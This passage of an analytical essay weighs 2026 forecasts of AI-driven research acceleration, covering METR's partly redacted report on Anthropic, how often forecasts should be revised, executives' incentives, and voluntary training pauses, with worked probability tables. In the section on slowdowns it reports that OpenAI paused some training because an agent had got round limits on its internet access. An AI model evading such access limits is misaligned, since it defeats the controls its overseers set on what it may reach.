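Ramez Naam did not change his position, and thinks that records of real work should replace the forecasters' models. He says his own case uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's evidence comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Neither set of data covers the whole industry, so Naam could be right about how often agents fail at OpenAI and Google while METR is right about Anthropic's pace.

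### How much one redacted report can support

One objection to the new forecasts is that they depend heavily on one investigation of one company, which then redacted most of the important evidence. The AI Futures Project itself distinguishes between METR's estimate of 1.9, which is based on a graph anyone can inspect, and the 80% share and resulting 1.7, for which the public has far less evidence. METR didn't publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or the key figures on research spending, and it published only part of its evidence about AI's contribution.

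Small changes to those estimates make a large difference. The table repeats the simple calculation for METR's main estimate, for both ends of the range around it, and for the 1.4 that includes other companies' models:

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, if AI caused half the acceleration | Pace due to AI, if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
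| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

The forecasters' best reply is that the report was their largest influence but not their only one. Methods that don't use it still give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. METR had also expected to find little acceleration, so it had no obvious motive to reach this result. Anthropic had already published a similar result about six weeks before the report, estimating a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

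These replies support the direction of the revision well, because even a mid-2028 date is earlier than the group's August medians, but they give weaker support for its size. The system card comes from the same company and the employees' reports are unreliable, so outsiders still have little independent evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration.

### Whether frequent revisions follow noise

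The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. A sceptic could say that a group that revises this often is reacting to the latest result.

Frequent revision is no fault in itself, because a forecaster should respond to new evidence whenever it appears. There is, however, a limit to how much a forecast should swing. If a careful forecaster gives an event a probability *p* and keeps revising until the answer is known, then on average:

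Total of the squared changes = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of an SAR before 2028. The expected total of the squared changes in their forecast is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. One jump to 60% is a change of 0.4, and its square is also 0.16, so a single large revision can be reasonable. If the forecast then fell back to 20% and rose to 60% again, the total would be 0.48, three times the amount expected from someone who weighed the evidence well.

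Nobody can run this test properly on one person's forecasts for one event, because the result depends heavily on luck. Kokotajlo's reversals also had identifiable causes, including corrections to the model and METR's trial with programmers. Still, he pushed his forecast back by about two years during 2025 and brought it forward by more than two years during 2026, which suggests he gave too much weight to some of the evidence.

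Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that the forecasters revised too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he asks why anyone needed to hear it from three people at METR before believing it. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Waiting was more reasonable than Mowshowitz allows, because the companies were describing their own products and METR had found earlier surveys of their staff misleading. But the August forecast does look overconfident. The forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to something that an outside investigation then found, so they should widen their range of dates as well as move it.

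### Company leaders as forecasters

Company leaders see evidence that nobody else can see, but short forecasts can help them raise money. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after METR published its report. Zvi's *AI #195* discusses the share sale alongside the possibility of superintelligent researchers within a year. Investors will pay more for a company whose product is improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic also chose which parts of METR's evidence the public and future shareholders could see.

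Google's leaders were also talking about AI improving itself. The post *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors on an earnings call that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected more of this over the next year. Neither gave a figure that anyone could check. Executives use earnings calls to reassure shareholders, though false statements there can have legal consequences.

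The commercial incentive doesn't always favour alarming forecasts. A company that says it may soon build something dangerous invites regulation, and a call to slow down could cost it sales. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) discloses that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. Yet he wants the companies to slow down now, though he says he speaks only for himself. Independent forecasters have commitments too. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause, and short timelines make a pause seem more urgent.

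Comparing a leader's forecast with his earlier ones removes some of this bias. In January 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, or between early 2028 and early 2030. His October forecast falls inside that range, so he has become more precise but hardly more optimistic. Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but wished that it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions, which would have let outsiders judge Anthropic's forecasting before the final date.

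### A deliberate slowdown as part of the forecast

Most earlier forecasts assumed that nobody would intervene to slow AI development. That assumption needed little discussion until 2026, when two leading companies paused some of their training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it said it would also pause other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, because an agent had got round limits on its internet access. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

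These pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving quickly even though its data covered the months around the suspension. A few weeks' delay hardly affects a forecast for the end of 2027, but the pauses show that a company will sometimes stop profitable work for safety reasons.

Longer delays are now under discussion. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to pace its progress and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies, and global cooperation. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, a second essay listed five things Amodei wants in AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI agreed to some form of embedded evaluators. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

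A forecast that assumes no slowdown can therefore differ a lot from a forecast of what will actually happen. The chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 is:

P(SAR) = P(no slowdown) × P(SAR without one) + P(slowdown) × P(SAR despite one)

Suppose that the chance is 60% without a slowdown and 15% with one.

| Chance of a substantial slowdown | Overall chance of an SAR by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
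| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 38% |

With these invented numbers, someone who thinks a slowdown is more than about 22% likely should expect an SAR after 2027, even though they agree that it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody intervened. A newspaper that leaves out "if nobody intervened" misreports this person as expecting an SAR in 2027.

The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2027 ends without an SAR after a three-month pause, the forecasters could blame the pause, while their critics could say the forecast was wrong. Defining "substantial" in advance, for example as a certain number of months without large training runs, would prevent some of that argument.

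Even a clear definition leaves a statistical problem, because companies and governments are more likely to intervene to slow AI down if it is advancing fast. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of being on a fast path and a 40% chance of being on a slow one, and that a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening on the fast path and a 10% chance on the slow path. AI is then on the fast path with no slowdown in 36% of cases, and on the slow path with no slowdown in another 36%. If no slowdown occurs, the chance that AI was on the fast path is therefore 50%, not 60%. Forecasters judged only on cases without a slowdown would seem to have overestimated AI's speed, even if their original 60% was correct.

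Forecasters also have less reason to be confident about politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2021 and found that the technical ones had mostly held up, including those about chatbots becoming agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024. Most of the forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture had not. Forecasters can't predict whether governments will agree to a pause by extending a trend, as they can with benchmark scores.
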